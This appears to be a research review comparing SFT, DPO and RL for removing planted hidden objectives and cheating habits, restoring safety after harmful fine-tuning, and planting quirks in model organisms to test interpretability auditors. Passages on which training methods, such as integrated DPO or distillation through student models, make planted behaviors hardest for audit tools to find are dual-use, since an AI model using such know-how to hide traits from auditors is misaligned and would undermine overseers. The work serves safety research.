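If all eight answers that GRPO samples for a prompt follow the cue, they earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the gradient. In the failed runs, every logged advantage was zero. PPO usually compares each answer with a predicted reward instead of a group average, but if the reward never varies, the prediction soon matches it.

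Suppose that a model shows the behavior with probability $p$ on every prompt and that its samples are independent. The chance that a group of eight contains both kinds of answer is

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

The share of mixed groups falls from 94% at a behavior rate of 70% to 57% at 90%, about 8% at 99%, and 0.8% at 99.9%. Real models will usually produce fewer mixed groups than this, because their uncertainty is spread unevenly across prompts. For example, a model that always follows the cue on 99 prompts and never does on the hundredth also has a rate of 99%, but it produces no mixed groups.

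SFT doesn't have this problem because the correct answer is in the training data. In the simple model with one adjustable score per answer, SFT raises the correct answer's score at a rate of $1-q$, where $q$ is the answer's current probability. RL with a reward of 1 for that answer raises it at an average rate of $q(1-q)$. If $q$ is 0.001, SFT raises the score about a thousand times as fast.

The seeds on which GRPO succeeded are harder to explain. The researchers sampled eight answers to each of 30 prompts from two of the planted Llama models, one from which GRPO later removed the behavior and one on which it failed. At ordinary sampling temperatures, neither model gave an answer that ignored the cue. The two starting points looked the same on this test, so the different outcomes probably came from luck. A rare correct answer early in training makes further correct answers more likely, and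 each of those can have the same effect.

Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely answers more common, gave equally erratic results. GRPO removed the metadata habit completely with groups of eight samples but not at all with groups of sixteen. The researchers suggest that the additional samples diluted the gradient. That effect is small, because one correct answer among sixteen contributes about three quarters as much to the average gradient as one among eight, and the larger group is nearly twice as likely to contain a correct answer. Chance seems at least as good an explanation for the difference.

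If certainty is the obstacle, RL should work on a less certain model. *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues), a follow-up that shares an author with the hidden-objectives study, planted a similar cheating habit but mixed in 20% clean examples. The planted models cheated about 70% of the time, measured as how often a misleading hint changed an answer that was correct without a hint.

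| | GPT-OSS-20B: cheating | GPT-OSS-20B: accuracy without hint | Qwen3-4B: cheating | Qwen3-4B: accuracy without hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.1% | 57.5% | 19.8% | 53.8% |
| After planting | 70.3% | 45.5% | 71.9% | 46.8% |
| SFT cleanup | 6.0% | 58.0% | 3.6% | 46.9% |
| GRPO cleanup | 6.3% | 55.5% | 79.1% | 23.6% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 8.0% | 56.5% | 1.2% | 40.3% |

In GPT-OSS-20B, GRPO now worked as well as SFT. When the same model's behavior rate was near 100%, GRPO had lowered it by at most half a point. The habit and the questions also differed between the two experiments, but the change fits the explanation. Mixed groups are not sufficient, however. Qwen started from about the same cheating rate, but GRPO alone damaged the model and did not remove the cheating. A short round of SFT beforehand prevented that, with some loss of accuracy.

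Choosing the right prompts may also help. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) studied coding models that went through different amounts of SFT before GRPO. The researchers used a calibration model to filter the RL problems, keeping only those that still gave that model a learning signal, so that answers within a group would earn different rewards.

### Why DPO left the habits in place

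DPO's failure needs a separate explanation because DPO doesn't depend on sampling. If each pair sets the correct answer against the one the cue suggests, training should reverse the model's choice. The researchers attribute the failure to what they call *margin saturation*, in which DPO's gradient shrinks as the gap between the two answers widens, and training may stall before the model changes its choice.

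This can happen when $\beta$ is large. Suppose the planted answer starts out $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as the correct one. With $\beta = 1$, once training has narrowed the log-ratio from 10 to 5, the weight on the pair has dropped from 0.5 to 0.007. The planted answer is still about 150 times as likely, so the model keeps choosing it. With $\beta = 0.01$, the weight at the same point would be 0.49, and training would continue almost at full strength. The researchers tried $\beta$ from 0.01 to 1, with up to ten passes through the data. Of 36 configurations, 35 removed nothing and one removed 0.6 points. If this saturation were the cause, the small values of $\beta$ should have done better.

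A possible explanation that fits the sweep better is that DPO never trains on the model's own cue-following answers, as the researchers note. The loss depends only on the answers in each pair, so it could fall to zero while the text the model actually writes stays as likely as before. A low learning rate could also be responsible, since the sweep varied only $\beta$ and the number of passes. Either way, the researchers go further than their evidence when they call the failure structural.

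In the 20-billion-parameter runs, the reported DPO loss fell from 1.59 to −7.70, but the standard DPO loss starts at 0.69 and cannot go below zero. The researchers may have logged a different quantity or used a different loss. Until that is clear, DPO's two failures and one success on this model are little evidence about standard DPO.

### When DPO repaired models best

In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used six fine-tuning methods to make safety-trained chat models less safe, then tried to repair the models with the same six methods. Four were forms of SFT that train small add-on modules (LoRA, QLoRA, AdaLoRA and IA3), and the other two were DPO and ORPO. They measured safety by having three other models judge the answers to 1,900 harmful questions.

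DPO restored Llama-3.1-8B's safety best, except in the models that LoRA or QLoRA had made unsafe. It also damaged the model's general ability the most. The Gemma-2-9B results were less informative because most of the harmful training had barely affected that model, so there was little to restore.

Part of DPO's advantage may come from that damage. The judges counted unsafe answers, so a model that is worse at answering anything could look safer. But the damage is unlikely to explain the whole advantage, since LoRA repair also reduced Llama's general ability considerably in some cases without giving the best safety scores.

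The learning rates don't explain the conflicting results either, at least not in the usual way. Zhang and colleagues used $2\times10^{-4}$ for the SFT methods and $3\times10^{-5}$ for DPO and ORPO, so DPO did better with a lower rate. Still, $3\times10^{-5}$ is high for DPO, even allowing for the higher rates that add-on modules often need. If the hidden-objectives study used a much lower rate, its DPO runs may have changed the models too little.

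The repair data probably matter more. In the hidden-objectives study, SFT imitated correct answers. Zhang and colleagues used general safety datasets in which the preferred answer only has to be more benign than the rejected one. SFT copies any faults in the preferred answer, whereas DPO learns from how the two answers differ. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that SFT overfits to the wording of the safe answers while DPO learns the underlying preference.

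The importance of the data is also supported by a further experiment, in which the researchers used ORPO to repair Llama with three different datasets. One general safety dataset cut the share of unsafe answers only from 74% to 63%, and another did considerably better. The most effective was the dataset that had caused the harm, with the safe refusal now marked as the preferred answer. The same match between planting and cleanup data favored SFT in the hidden-objectives study. Over five rounds of harm and repair, however, each repair restored less safety than the last and each round of harmful training had less effect, so repair did not cleanly reverse the harm.

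The repairs needed in the two studies also differed. Llama had already learned to refuse harmful requests, so DPO only had to restore that behavior. The smaller models in the hidden-objectives study had to stop following a cue and correctly answer a different question each time. Making a harmful answer less likely is often enough to make a refusal the most likely alternative, but a model doesn't learn which of the other options is right just because one wrong option becomes less likely.

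### A case where the loss itself matters

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used more comparable data for the cleanup methods. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with SFT on survey questions that US Democrats and Republicans answer differently. By varying the mix of answers, they produced eleven models whose agreement with the Democratic answer ranged from 0 to 99%. They then trained each model again on new mixes and looked for the mix that would balance its answers evenly between the two parties.

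A second round of SFT reached that balance for all eleven models when the new mix was between 40 and 60% Democratic. DPO on a balanced mix left the models close to where they had started. DPO needed a clear majority of opposing answers to move a strongly partisan model to the middle, and that majority had to be larger when the initial preference was stronger. When the training included GRPO, no mix worked for some models, which is expected if nearly all of a model's samples choose the same option.

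The DPO result follows from the loss. Suppose that a share $s$ of the pairs for a question favor the opposing answer, and let $g$ be the change in the log-ratio of the opposing answer to the original one. The expected loss is

$$-s\log\sigma(\beta g) - (1-s)\log\sigma(-\beta g)$$

and it is lowest when $\sigma(\beta g) = s$. With a balanced mix, $s = 0.5$ and $g = 0$, so the best solution is to leave the preference exactly as it is in the reference model. SFT on the same mix is lowest when each answer has a probability of one half, whatever the model preferred before.

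If a model gives its preferred answer 99% of the time, $g$ must be $\log 99$, or about 4.6, to reach an even balance. With $\beta = 0.1$, that requires 61% of the pairs to oppose that answer. If the model gives the answer 99.99% of the time, 72% must oppose it. DPO therefore preserves an existing preference when the new data are mixed, because it measures change from a reference model. This difference between the objectives would remain even if the data were matched.

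This result suggests that SFT is the more predictable way to correct a bias when good and bad examples are mixed, but Liu and colleagues point out that SFT also exaggerated imbalances in the data more than most of the other training sequences they tried. The result doesn't explain why DPO failed on the hidden objectives, where all the preference pairs were consistent and the best solution was to stop using the cue entirely. It also doesn't conflict with DPO's success in the safety repairs, where the labels were also fairly consistent.

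### Quirks that survive and edits that don't

Developers usually run DPO and RL after SFT for reasons other than removing a specific behavior, and unwanted habits from the SFT data may survive. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traced several such habits in Tülu 3. In one mathematics dataset from its SFT mix, the questions often used LaTeX, a notation for formulas, and 65% of the answers used a Python module for symbolic mathematics. Tülu 3 can't run Python, but it learned to write calls to the module and invent the results. Adding LaTeX to ordinary problems without changing their meaning made the model do this 50% more often and lowered its accuracy.

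The habit persisted through both DPO and a final stage of RL that rewarded correct mathematical answers. Murray and colleagues followed three more quirks, including very short answers in Malay and Indonesian, through the same checkpoints. DPO and RL strengthened some and weakened others, with no clear pattern, but generally did not remove them.

This is limited evidence about DPO and RL, because neither stage was designed to remove the quirks. A preference pair about helpfulness doesn't train the model to change the length of its Malay answers unless the two answers happen to differ in that way. The DPO stage also made such small updates that most of the model's stored weights did not change. Changing the SFT data worked better. In separate training runs, Murray and colleagues reduced another quirk, a tendency to deny true statements about inventors, by removing the examples that caused it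 or adding ones that confirmed true statements.

In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) weakened the refusal direction in five models by editing their weights directly rather than through training. The edit lowered the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 6%. They then gave the models routine further training. The models refused 61% of the time after SFT and 7% of the time after RL with PPO. Averaged over the models, SFT undid 69% of the edit's effect and RL undid 2%.

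The researchers warn against crediting SFT for the difference, because the two runs used different datasets and settings. SFT ran for 1,024 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, and PPO for about 420 steps at $10^{-6}$. The number of refusals in each run may matter even more. About 0.1% of the 262,144 SFT examples, or roughly 260, were written refusals. PPO used about 107,000 prompts, of which a similar share were harmful. If PPO sampled one answer per prompt and the model refused 6% of the harmful ones, as it did at the start of training, there would have been only six or seven refusals to reinforce. This is a milder version of the problem that stopped GRPO in the hidden-objectives study.

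SFT brought refusal back without reversing the edit. In every run, training canceled less than 1% of the original change to the weights, and the amount of refusal that returned did not correlate significantly with how far the edited direction recovered. The models must have come to refuse through a different mechanism, which Glass and colleagues did not trace. SFT, like DPO, can therefore bypass an existing mechanism, and the return of a behavior doesn't show that its old mechanism has returned.

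### Whether the planting method matters

A few results bear on whether the training method affects how easily a behavior can be removed. Liu and colleagues took models trained with SFT alone or with SFT followed by DPO, GRPO or both, and then trained them on the opposing party's answers. The methods used after SFT explained little of the variation in how many answers flipped. Whether every stage had reinforced the same preference mattered more. After three stages of training, models that had leaned Republican throughout switched on 25% of questions, while those that had started Republican and ended Democratic switched on 83%. But every model began with SFT, so the study can't show how a preference installed by DPO alone would compare.

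The method used to remove a behavior didn't clearly affect how much of it returned. In He and colleagues' experiment, SFT and GRPO left GPT-OSS-20B with almost the same cheating rate, 6.0% and 6.3%, so the comparison is close to behavior-matched. After the same further training on 6,000 reasoning examples, the rates were 11.5% and 12.7%. Each rate is based on only about 110 questions, so the final gap is one or two questions.

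Changing the training setup had a larger effect. He and colleagues also started some GRPO answers partway through a recorded cheating answer, so that the model practiced recovering from a bad start. This cut the cheating rate to 1.7%, and the same further training raised it only to 3.8%. They also tested broad misalignment from insecure code, using general safety data for the cleanup because there was no cue to target. When they retrained the cleaned models on the insecure code, misalignment rose by up to 30 points after the other methods but hardly at all after GRPO with bad starts.

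Zhang and colleagues come closest to varying how the behavior was trained in. After training with LoRA, QLoRA, AdaLoRA or ORPO, Llama gave unsafe answers to 68 to 76% of the harmful questions. Each repair method except DPO then worked about equally well across the four groups of models, even though the first three had learned the behavior through SFT and the ORPO models through a preference loss. DPO was the best repair for the AdaLoRA and ORPO models but not for the LoRA and QLoRA models. LoRA, QLoRA and AdaLoRA all used SFT, so the loss that installed the behavior can't explain why DPO was the best repair for only one of the three.

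## How the training method affects attempts to find a planted behavior

Detection studies have varied the training method used to plant a behavior more than removal studies have. Most removal studies planted the behavior by one method and varied how they tried to remove it. In a detection study, researchers train a known behavior into a model, called a *model organism*, and check whether an interpretability tool, or an auditor using one, can find it. Because they know what is hidden, they can grade the tool, which is much harder with a problem that arose by accident in ordinary training.

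A tool's score for finding a planted behavior means little if planting leaves a trace that ordinary training would not, because the tool can score well by detecting the trace. *Three types of model organism* distinguishes models built to resemble a real case from models built as a worst case, which are meant to bound how hard a problem could be. An artificial trace makes the first kind less realistic and the second too easy. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note, calls for more natural model organisms.

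*AuditBench* (2026), which introduced a set of models with hidden behaviors, notes that training methods can make a model systematically easier or harder to audit. It therefore planted the behaviors using either chat transcripts or synthetic documents, then trained the models not to confess, using SFT for some and KTO, a preference loss, for others. However, Szablewski and colleagues point out that *AuditBench* did not explicitly match how often the variants showed the planted behaviors.

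### A readable trace on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 model organisms with the models they were finetuned from, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some of the organisms had learned false facts from synthetic documents. Others gave bad advice, kept a word secret in a guessing game, or expressed a love of cats after training on number sequences.

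The researchers ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text through each pair of models. For each of the first five token positions $j$, they averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x_i)\Big)$$

The differences reflected the planted behaviors even though the text was unrelated to them. When the researchers translated the difference vectors into tokens, 20 to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training topic. When they added the vectors to the tuned models' activations during generation, a model trained on false baking facts responded to a request for a joke about a barista with a method for baking cakes.

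An AI agent that saw these results and could send the models up to five prompts identified the broad training topic for 91% of the organisms. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example concerns cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the component of the tuned model's activations along $\bar\delta_j$ with the original model's value. All three models they tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. Two became better at predicting ordinary text, which supports the overfitting explanation. The third became slightly worse at this, but about as much as when they replaced activations along unrelated directions.

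Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the trace considerably, even at one part to ten, although the models sometimes learned the false facts less well. Broad chat tuning left little or no trace. A tool that does well on narrowly trained model organisms may therefore be detecting something that ordinary post-training doesn't produce. The study varied the data but not the loss, so it doesn't show whether DPO would leave the same kind of trace.

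### The same quirk planted seven ways

Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless quirks in OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 models of about one billion parameters: false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They trained 61 models in total, including models from repeated runs and from a second version of the submarine data.

Six of the seven methods are *post-hoc*, meaning they start from a model that has already completed post-training. The researchers used SFT on chat transcripts that show the quirk, SFT on synthetic documents such as news articles that express it indirectly, and DPO on pairs in which only the preferred answer shows it. They ran each of these with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh method, *integrated DPO*, repeats OLMo's original DPO stage from the preceding checkpoint, with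 less than 2.5% of the roughly 378,000 preference pairs changed or added to carry the quirk. For Gemma, the researchers added a DPO stage that used OLMo's data.

After training, the OLMo models showed the cake quirk on about 30% of relevant prompts, up from 3%; the Italian-food quirk on about 12%, up from 3%; and the submarine quirk on about 77%, up from 21%. The rates were closely matched in percentage points, but less so in relative terms for Italian food, where they ranged from 9.2% to 14.5%. On unrelated prompts, the quirks appeared 0.14% of the time on average. The researchers also checked whether a language model could guess the quirk from ordinary outputs. It often could for the OLMo submarine models trained on documents, so they left all the document-trained submarine models out of the main results.

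They then tried to find the quirks with four tools, mostly by comparing each organism with the checkpoint before the DPO stage. The first tool, an *activation oracle*, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The researchers gave it activation differences from 20 unrelated prompts and asked a general question about what information they contained. A second language model, which was not told the quirk, read the oracle's descriptions and guessed what the training had changed. The oracle's accuracy is the share of judgments in which these guesses were judged correct. The second tool, activation steering, worked much as in the study by Minder and colleagues, and a language model again had to guess the quirk from the results.

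The *logit lens* treats an activation $h_\ell$ from layer $\ell$ as if it came from the last layer and converts it into probabilities for the next token:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the model's final activation into token scores. The *Jacobian lens* first multiplies $h_\ell$ by $J_\ell = \mathbb{E}[\partial h_{\text{final}}/\partial h_\ell]$, an estimate of how a change in layer $\ell$ affects the final activation. For both lenses, the score is the average probability on quirk-related tokens among the top 100. A judge who knows the quirk picks out those tokens, so this test is easier than guessing the quirk.

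The researchers also tried sparse autoencoders on the Gemma models but found little signal above the noise on unrelated prompts.

### No method was consistently the easiest to read

The table gives the logit-lens scores for the OLMo models, using the highest of the three layers tested.

| Training | Cakes | Italian food | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 0.20% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| DPO, mixed with other data | 0.03% | 1.9% | 9.5% |
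| DPO, unmixed | 0.07% | 0.9% | 20.8% |
| SFT on transcripts, mixed | 0.01% | 0.1% | 16.2% |
| SFT on transcripts, unmixed | 0.04% | 0.1% | 68.7% |
| SFT on documents, mixed | 2.1% | 0.1% | excluded |
| SFT on documents, unmixed | 2.4% | 0.04% | excluded |

The cake quirk was most readable after training on documents, the preference for Italian food after DPO, and the submarine quirk after SFT on transcripts. Many of the small values are no higher than the judge's error rate, so the order within the first two columns is uncertain. But the rankings from the other tools also differed between quirks, and some differed between OLMo and Gemma.

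Random variation in training probably doesn't explain this. When Szablewski and colleagues retrained the cake models on the same data in two other orders, most scores changed very little. That is a fairly weak test, though, because the tools originally found little in most of the cake models.

The source of the data also mattered. The original submarine data came from existing datasets, with answers rewritten to include submarines. When a language model wrote new prompts and answers instead, the quirk was generally harder to read, even though the behavior appeared at a similar rate, and the ranking of the methods changed.

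Mixing in unrelated data worked well for Minder and colleagues but was unreliable here. In eight comparisons with the activation oracle, it clearly lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Minder and colleagues kept the amount of fine-tuning data fixed as they added other text, so some of their models also learned the false facts less well, whereas Szablewski and colleagues compared behavior-matched models. This difference may explain part of the disagreement, but the false facts weakened markedly in only one of Minder and colleagues' three models.

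### The same answers under SFT and DPO

This comparison of SFT and DPO is better controlled than most. SFT on transcripts used the prompts and preferred answers from the post-hoc DPO pairs, and both methods started from the same checkpoint. They also used the same learning rate for OLMo's cake models and original submarine models. The main remaining differences were DPO's rejected answers and the amount of training. For example, the unmixed submarine model trained with DPO on 368 pairs mentioned submarines on 74.9% of military prompts, and the one trained with SFT on 1,040 transcripts did so on 75.2%.

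The logit lens gave different results for the last two layers of these models:

| Submarine model | Next-to-last layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, unmixed | 10.1% | 20.8% |
| SFT on transcripts, unmixed | 0.3% | 68.7% |
| DPO, mixed | 7.3% | 9.5% |
| SFT on transcripts, mixed | 0.8% | 16.2% |

Submarine-related tokens stood out almost only in the last layer after SFT, but were already visible in the next-to-last layer after DPO. DPO also had the higher score in that layer for the other two quirks, both with and without mixing, although the cake scores are too small to be strong evidence.

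This is some of the best available evidence that SFT and DPO can change a model's internals differently even when they teach the same behavior from the same answers. Nguyen and colleagues, by contrast, found similar refusal directions after SFT and ORPO, but ORPO's loss includes the SFT loss. The evidence for a difference comes from only one run per submarine variant, on a very small model.

Detectability is a poor measure of structure. SFT appears to leave the more obvious trace in the last layer but the less obvious one in the layer before it. Neither result identifies the components that make the model mention submarines. Finding those would take a circuit study. A low score is even harder to interpret, because the quirk might be inactive on unrelated prompts, spread over many directions, or encoded in a way that the tool can't translate.

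The DPO loss gives one reason to expect different traces. Its gradient is proportional to

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

Suppose the preferred answer tells the user to bake a cake at 450°F and the rejected answer is identical except that it says 350°F. The terms for the words before the number are the same in both answers, so they cancel. The terms for later words cancel only partly, because the number before them differs. DPO therefore acts mainly on the false fact, while SFT raises the probability of every word in the preferred answer, including words that reflect only its topic or style. Despite SFT's broader effect, the rankings don't show that its trace is consistently easier to find.

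### Quirks planted during the original post-training

Quirks trained in with integrated DPO were among the hardest to detect. With the activation oracle and steering, this method's score was essentially the lowest or second lowest for every quirk in both OLMo and Gemma. The main exception was the logit lens on the Italian-food quirk, where it scored highest.

Szablewski and colleagues consider this method more realistic because an accidental habit would also come from a small part of a large, varied dataset. If they are right, post-hoc organisms may make current tools look better than they are.

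The DPO loss can't explain why integrated DPO was harder to read than post-hoc DPO, because both use it. Integrated training diluted the quirk data to roughly one pair in 40 or fewer, compared with one in two in the mixed post-hoc runs. It also took place earlier, used larger batches and usually had a lower learning rate. The study did not include a model with the quirk in OLMo's original SFT stage. Such a model would help show whether DPO contributes to the low scores or whether diluted SFT data would hide a quirk just as well.

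### Students of trained models

The researchers found a less resource-intensive way to make a quirk hard to detect. They had each trained organism act as a teacher by answering prompts, then trained a clean student model on those answers with SFT. Because copies of the same model can pass traits to each other through hidden signals, OLMo students learned from Gemma teachers and Gemma students from OLMo teachers. The researchers stopped training when a student showed the quirk about as often as its teacher.

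| Models | Activation-oracle accuracy |
|---|---|
| Directly trained, all methods | 41.1% |
| Directly trained, integrated DPO only | 10.8% |
| Students of all trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of teachers trained by SFT on transcripts | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained by SFT on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of DPO-trained teachers | 5.6% |

All the students learned through SFT, so the SFT loss alone doesn't make a quirk easy to read. Students of DPO teachers and students of transcript-trained teachers also learned from answers to the same prompts, at similar behavior rates, so the gap between 5.6% and 28.9% must come mainly from what the teachers wrote.

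The students' training data showed the quirk less often than the directly trained models' data did, because a teacher shows its quirk only some of the time. A teacher with the Italian-food quirk, for instance, favored Italian food in only about 12% of its answers to food questions, whereas the original transcripts were written to show the quirk. This difference may help explain why students were harder to read than directly trained models. It can't explain why the type of teacher mattered, because all the teachers of a given quirk showed it at similar rates.

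Szablewski and colleagues suggest that post-hoc organisms are easy to read partly because they learn the unnatural style of their training data, whereas students learn from a teacher's ordinary writing. This could also explain the gap between teachers, though nobody has tested it directly. A teacher trained with SFT may pass on some of the style of its transcripts, while one trained with DPO may have less of that style to pass on because DPO largely cancels what two answers share.

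Distillation did not always hide a quirk. The researchers also made teachers by instructing a model to show the quirk, without training it to do so, and the students of these teachers were among the easiest to read. But the instructed models brought up the quirk on up to 12.5% of unrelated prompts, and some of their students revealed it in ordinary conversation, so the comparison with students of trained teachers is confounded.

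### DPO and closeness to the starting model

*How to train your model organism* judges model organisms by more than how often they show the planted behavior. A good organism should also keep the starting model's knowledge and conversational ability, write in a similar way, and show no obvious trace of the training topic in its activations. The study recommends DPO over SFT on these grounds.

Its best-controlled evidence comes from 80 released models that follow a hidden rule when advising whether to buy a car. The original developers had used SFT to train Gemma 2 models with 2 billion parameters to answer yes or no. The new study retrained each model with DPO from the same starting point, on the same number of examples, until it followed the rule at least 95% of the time. The learning rate was the same as for SFT in 63 of the 80 cases and sometimes higher in the rest, so a lower rate cannot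 explain the results.

The SFT models kept 86% of the original model's score on a conversation test, and the DPO models kept about 94%. A judge shown samples of mathematical reasoning could tell an SFT model from the original about 77% of the time, and a DPO model from the original about 55% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The one-word answers may explain much of this gap. In the simple softmax model used earlier, SFT on "yes" lowers the score of every other token, while DPO on the pair "yes" and "no" changes only those two scores. A chat model might normally begin with an explanation, which SFT would discourage and DPO would not. In an example from the paper, the released SFT model gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision. DPO may have preserved more of the model because the SFT data taught an unwanted format along with the rule. With full-length answers in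 the model's own style, the difference could be smaller.

The study's second set of organisms is less informative about the effect of the loss. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to show three biases when answering medical questions, such as recommending aggressive treatment for young patients. Among models that learned the bias well enough, those trained with DPO kept 88 to 99% of the original medical accuracy, and those trained with SFT kept 74 to 89%. But the learning rates were about ten times as high for SFT as for DPO, and the DPO models were trained on a mixture of the DPO loss and an SFT loss on the preferred answer. Without the SFT loss, the average rate of the age bias fell from 63% to 17%, and many answers became unreadable.

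Another experiment added a KL penalty to SFT to test whether the reference model explains DPO's advantage. Medical accuracy hardly changed, which gives little support to that explanation, though only one penalty strength was tried.

SFT and DPO learned from similar material in all these comparisons, except that DPO also used rejected answers. But in the versions mixed with general chat data, the two methods also used different chat datasets.

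Training on documents changed the format much more. *How to train your model organism* applied a version of Minder and colleagues' test to 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' OLMo models. In the cake models trained on documents, 22 to 25% of the decoded tokens related to the quirk, compared with less than 6% in every other model, including all those trained by SFT on transcripts. The trace in these models therefore seems to depend more on the data and the quirk than on the SFT loss.

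### Closer to the original, but sometimes easier to read

In the car-buying experiment in *How to train your model organism*, an AI agent tried to work out each rule from ten of the model's decisions and the output of a tool. The logit lens tended to become more useful as a model's knowledge and conversational ability recovered after DPO retraining, although one might expect a model that has changed less to be harder to audit.

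One rule depended largely on the brand of car. Across six cases in which the model rejected a BMW, the token for BMW appeared among the logit lens's top ten 13 times before retraining and 64 times after. The agent usually proposed a rule based only on price with the original model, but usually included the brand as well with the retrained one. However, of the nine methods of recovering the rule, only the logit lens showed a robust link of this kind.

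The 19 OLMo models showed a similar pattern. General knowledge and the logit-lens score had a correlation of 0.76, mostly because DPO models did better than SFT models on both. But the pattern disappeared when the lens was applied to the difference between a model's activations and those of an earlier checkpoint, rather than to the model's activations alone. The activation oracle did not show the pattern with either input.

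The scores behind the correlation are also very small. In the submarine models, relevant tokens had a probability of 0.07% to 0.09% after DPO and about 0.02% after SFT. The most frequent token counted as relevant after DPO was "/sub", which could just as well come from a file path. The published token lists don't include the untrained model, so some of these tokens may have been present before training. In that case, the difference would come from SFT removing them, not from DPO making the quirk more visible.

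In the medical models, closeness to the original model had no consistent effect. An AI auditor investigated 163 of them, with or without interpretability tools. For the race bias, the Jacobian lens showed more relevant tokens in models that kept more medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49), but for the gender bias, it showed fewer in models that kept more conversational ability (−0.40).

The auditor's success without interpretability tools depended much more on whether the models' written reasoning mentioned the bias. It did so in 79% of biased answers for race, 44% for gender and 9% for age, and the auditor found the race bias easiest to find and the age bias hardest. Across all the models, the correlation between these mentions and the auditor's score was 0.79. A planted behavior can thus be easy to find because the model's written reasoning mentions it, whatever internal structure produces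 it.

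## Choosing a method to instill a safety property or to model a threat

A developer who trains a model to be honest wants the honesty to be reliable, carry over to unfamiliar situations and survive later training. A researcher who plants dishonesty in a model to test an auditing tool wants it to resemble the real problem in how it arose and how the network produces it, even if a more artificial version would be easier to train. An obvious internal trace can invalidate the researcher's test, though it does no harm in a safety property. A safety property that ordinary training erases is of little use, but a planted behavior that fragile may still accurately reproduce a real behavior that is equally fragile.

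### Choosing a method for a safety property

| Question | If yes | If no | Basis for the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model already show the behavior sometimes? | RL can make it more frequent | Begin with SFT | Direct evidence |
| Must training overwrite a strong old behavior? | SFT on corrected answers to similar prompts | RL, or SFT on the model's own good answers | Partly inference, since cleanup studies disagree |
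| Must the behavior extend to unfamiliar situations? | Include reasons in the examples | Plain examples may be enough | Direct evidence from a few models |

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a formula that makes the first question precise. Let $s$ be a score for some trait of an answer, and let $\omega$ be the factor by which one update changes the answer's probability. The average level of the trait, $T$, then changes by the covariance of the two, a result known in evolutionary biology as the Price equation. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, and that appears in a share $p$ of answers, it becomes

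$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) = p(1-p)\,(\bar\omega_1 - \bar\omega_0)$$

where $\bar\omega_1$ and $\bar\omega_0$ are the average factors for answers with and without the trait. If an update makes answers with the trait 1.5 times as likely, a trait at 20% rises to 30%, but one at 0.1% rises only to 0.15%. At $p = 0$, nothing changes, however much the reward favors the trait.

The equation also covers SFT, which, unlike RL, does not need the model to produce an answer before training can reinforce it.

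A developer can check the starting rate by sampling, but a small sample may miss a rare behavior. If the model shows a behavior once in 1,000 answers, a sample of 1,600 answers has a one-in-five chance of containing no example. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a way to forecast what RL will do from the SFT checkpoint. One of its equations predicts the gain in reward from how much the rewards vary among answers to the same prompt. With a constant fitted on one run, its predictions for individual parts of the reward correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. The equation predicts no gain when every answer in a group earns the same reward, as happened in the failed GRPO cleanups.

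When a model does not show the behavior, a developer can sometimes draw it out with instructions. In *Teaching Claude Why*, an account of safety training at Anthropic, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) added instructions about ethics and transparency to the prompt while Claude generated answers, then removed the instructions before using the answers for SFT. The model thus learned from text that Claude had written but would not normally have produced. Once the behavior appears without the instructions, the developer can follow with RL.

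The answer to the second question depends heavily on the available data. SFT removed planted habits best when the cleanup data contained corrected answers to similar questions, while DPO restored safety best in a study that used general preference data. When the labels conflict, DPO tends to preserve the starting model's preference. Trying SFT first is therefore reasonable when correct answers exist. However, no study has compared the methods on a deeply established behavior in a frontier model.

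One result from production models suggests that SFT can have a large influence. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* applied SFT on Gemini's usual data to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained. The resulting models scored much like the production versions on tests of ethical dilemmas, refusals and cheating at programming. The researchers warn against extending this to other model families. The result also shows only that Gemini's later training changed these scores little, and other RL training might change them more.

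Removing bad examples from SFT data can't reliably replace adding good ones. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?* reports that such filtering often works surprisingly poorly. Murray and colleagues reduced a quirk in Tülu 3 by removing examples, but they had already traced the quirk to particular data.

### Why reasons help

Several developers now train models on the principles behind a behavior as well as on the behavior itself. *Deliberative Alignment*, a 2024 paper from OpenAI, describes teaching a model the text of a safety specification and training it to reason about that text before it answers. Kutasov and colleagues tested how much training on the principles adds.

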